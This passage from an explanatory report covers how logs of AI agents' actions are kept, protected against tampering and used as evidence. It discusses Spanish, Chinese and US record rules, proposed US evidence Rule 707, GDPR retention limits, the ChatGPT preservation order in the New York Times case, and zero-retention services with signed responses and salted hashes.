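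Spain's AI regulator has gone further than the Act in a guide that it describes as not legally binding. AESIA (2025) recommends that records be accurate, complete and free from unauthorised changes, and suggests that each one carry a unique identifier and the identity of the user or system that logged the event. These are good measures against intruders and careless staff, but the guide makes the system's owner responsible for the records. It also defines authenticity as the absence of tampering by unauthorised users, which does not cover an administrator who edits a log on the company's instructions.

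### Duties outside the AI Act

Some older rules are stricter about altered records than the AI Act is. Of the rules in the table below, only China's rule on AI-generated content was written for agents, but all of them apply when an agent creates or handles the records they cover.

| Rule | Who must keep records | What and for how long | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures (in force September 2025) | Services that supply AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request | Logs that include who received it; at least 6 months | Not specified |
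| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | Business communications; at least 3 years | Storage that nobody can overwrite, or an audit trail that can recreate the original |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA), Security Rule | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | A means of recording activity in systems with health data; no fixed period for these logs | Safeguards for the health data, with no specific method for the logs |
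| US Food and Drug Administration, Part 11 | Companies that keep records electronically under the agency's rules | Time-stamped trail of each entry, change and deletion; as long as the record itself | A change must not hide the earlier entry |

China's rule is intended to make people traceable. A user can ask for a picture without a visible label, but if it later deceives somebody, the service can check its log to see who received it. The country's Cybersecurity Law already required network operators in general to keep network logs for at least six months.

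The US rule for brokers shows that legislators can write a tamper-evidence requirement in a few lines. Until 2023, brokers who stored records electronically had to use media that couldn't be rewritten. They may now use an ordinary system if it records every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that a regulator can recover the original. The broker must also name an executive or an outside company that commits to giving regulators access.

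If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to keep that email for three years, but the rule doesn't clearly cover the prompt or the model's reasoning behind it. HIPAA requires companies to keep certain documentation for six years but sets no period for activity logs. Many companies keep those logs for six years too, to be safe.

### Would a court accept the log?

To admit a log as evidence, US federal courts require only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party offering it claims. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic system produces accurate records, which usually removes the need to call a witness. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification for copies of data verified by a process such as comparing hashes. The opponent can still argue that the log is false, and the jury decides how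 much to believe.

The federal evidence rules fit less well when a machine has drawn a conclusion. In August 2025 the committee that drafts them published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. If a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and the same statement from a human would count as expert testimony, the judge would have to apply the tests for expert testimony. The output would need to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

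In the email case, an entry showing that the mail server accepted a message at 14:22 is an ordinary machine record, and Rule 707 shouldn't affect it. A language model's written finding that hidden text in message 121 caused the leak is different because a human investigator who made the same finding would be testifying as an expert. The firm would then have to show that the model reads logs reliably, and the error rates from the tests of AI log readers described earlier would give the other side ample grounds to dispute that.

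The Justice Department's representative voted against publishing the proposal, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Any version would still need approval from the judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, then a waiting period in Congress, so it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

The committee also drafted a rule for deepfakes, which bears more directly on repudiation, but held it in reserve. Under this rule, an opponent who called an item of evidence an AI fabrication would first have to produce some support for that claim. Only then would the party offering the item have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. Without that first step, anyone faced with an embarrassing recording or chat log can call it a fake and offer no support.

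### Why a firm can't simply keep everything

The sample record for the email case contains the employee's name and words, and two retrieved messages that other people wrote. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm must have a lawful reason and a stated purpose for holding this data, keep no more than the purpose requires, and set a point for deleting it. A possible future need is a weak purpose. The AI Act defers to these rules, since Articles 19 and 26 set the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data-protection law.

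People can also ask a company to erase their data. The GDPR allows the company to refuse if a law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. So the deployer of a recruitment agent could refuse to erase a log that Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to keep. The engineering firm has no such duty to keep its correspondence agent's logs, so it would have to rely on the prospect of a claim, which is easier to show after the drawing leaks than before.

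Access logs can be personal data that an individual is entitled to see. In a 2023 case against the Finnish bank Pankki S, a man who was both a customer and an employee wanted to know who had looked at his account. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but generally not which employees had done so. A person whose messages an agent has read could probably make a similar request, and a firm without logs would have trouble answering it.

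A firm can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of a record longer than others. It might store the full text of prompts and retrieved documents for a few weeks, but each action's time, tool, recipient and approval for several years. It can also replace names with codes and store the list matching codes to names separately, though the GDPR still treats the coded data as personal. If the log's hash chain contains only a hash of each text combined with a random value (a salt), the firm can delete the text and its salt without breaking the chain.

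The firm chooses the schedule before it knows what anyone will dispute, so it may delete evidence that is needed later. If it kept full text for only two weeks, the log in the email case would still show the outside address but not the hidden instruction that might clear the employee. Keeping the full record for a few months would be much safer for agents that can send files outside the firm.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

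Once a party expects a lawsuit, US law requires it to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records, even if it would normally delete them. If it carelessly loses some, a court can order measures to make up for the loss. The court must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records before it can tell a jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party.

This duty conflicted with users' privacy in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to read articles without paying might be more likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats within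 30 days.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with no-retention contracts. OpenAI kept everyone else's deleted conversations on its servers, in a separate store with restricted access.

OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue saving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

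In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a different set of conversations, a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT chats with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and supply only the relevant chats. According to the company, the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it predated the preservation order.

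Removing names and account numbers doesn't make a conversation anonymous if the user described her job, town and illness in it. The judges relied on removing these identifiers and on a protective order limiting who could read the chats, and they gave weight to users' choice to send their words to OpenAI. A court can override a chatbot provider's promise to delete conversations, but it can't order a provider to preserve what it never stored. This has made services that don't store conversations more attractive.

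### Services that retain nothing

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider processes a request in memory, returns the reply and stores neither. Providers including OpenAI and Anthropic have offered such terms to approved business customers, sometimes with exceptions for legal duties or suspected misuse. Law firms and hospitals may want these terms because they handle confidential information. Providers usually still keep billing data, such as the account, time, model and number of tokens.

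Under a zero-retention agreement, an agent's deployer loses one of the few outside records it could check its own log against. *Hearsay* checked its ledger against the provider's stored conversations, which wouldn't have existed under zero retention. In the email case, the provider could show from its billing data that the firm's account had called `draftsman-large` at 14:22 and received, say, 61 tokens. That would refute a claim that no call took place. It wouldn't show whether those tokens contained a request to send the drawing, so the provider couldn't prove its denial that they did.

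Signed responses, as in the AEX proposal, would fill most of this gap, because the customer stores the text and the signature and the provider keeps only its signing key. If the firm later produced an unsigned request to email the drawing, the provider could reasonably dispute it because the signature was missing, as long as the provider signed every reply.

The customer could still withhold a reply that hurt its case. To guard against this, the provider could keep a 32-byte salted hash of each exchange and leave the random salt with the customer. The provider could then count the exchanges and check any transcript the customer produced, but it could not read the exchanges from the hashes. The contract should mention the hashes, because the provider would technically be retaining some data.

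Proving that a provider deletes the text is harder, because a copy leaves no trace in the customer's records. An auditor can inspect the provider's systems on a particular day. Hardware attestation can show which software handled a request, and if that software is public, outsiders can check that it has no code for saving conversations. Without an audit or attestation, the customer has only the provider's contractual promise and a claim for damages if a copy surfaces.
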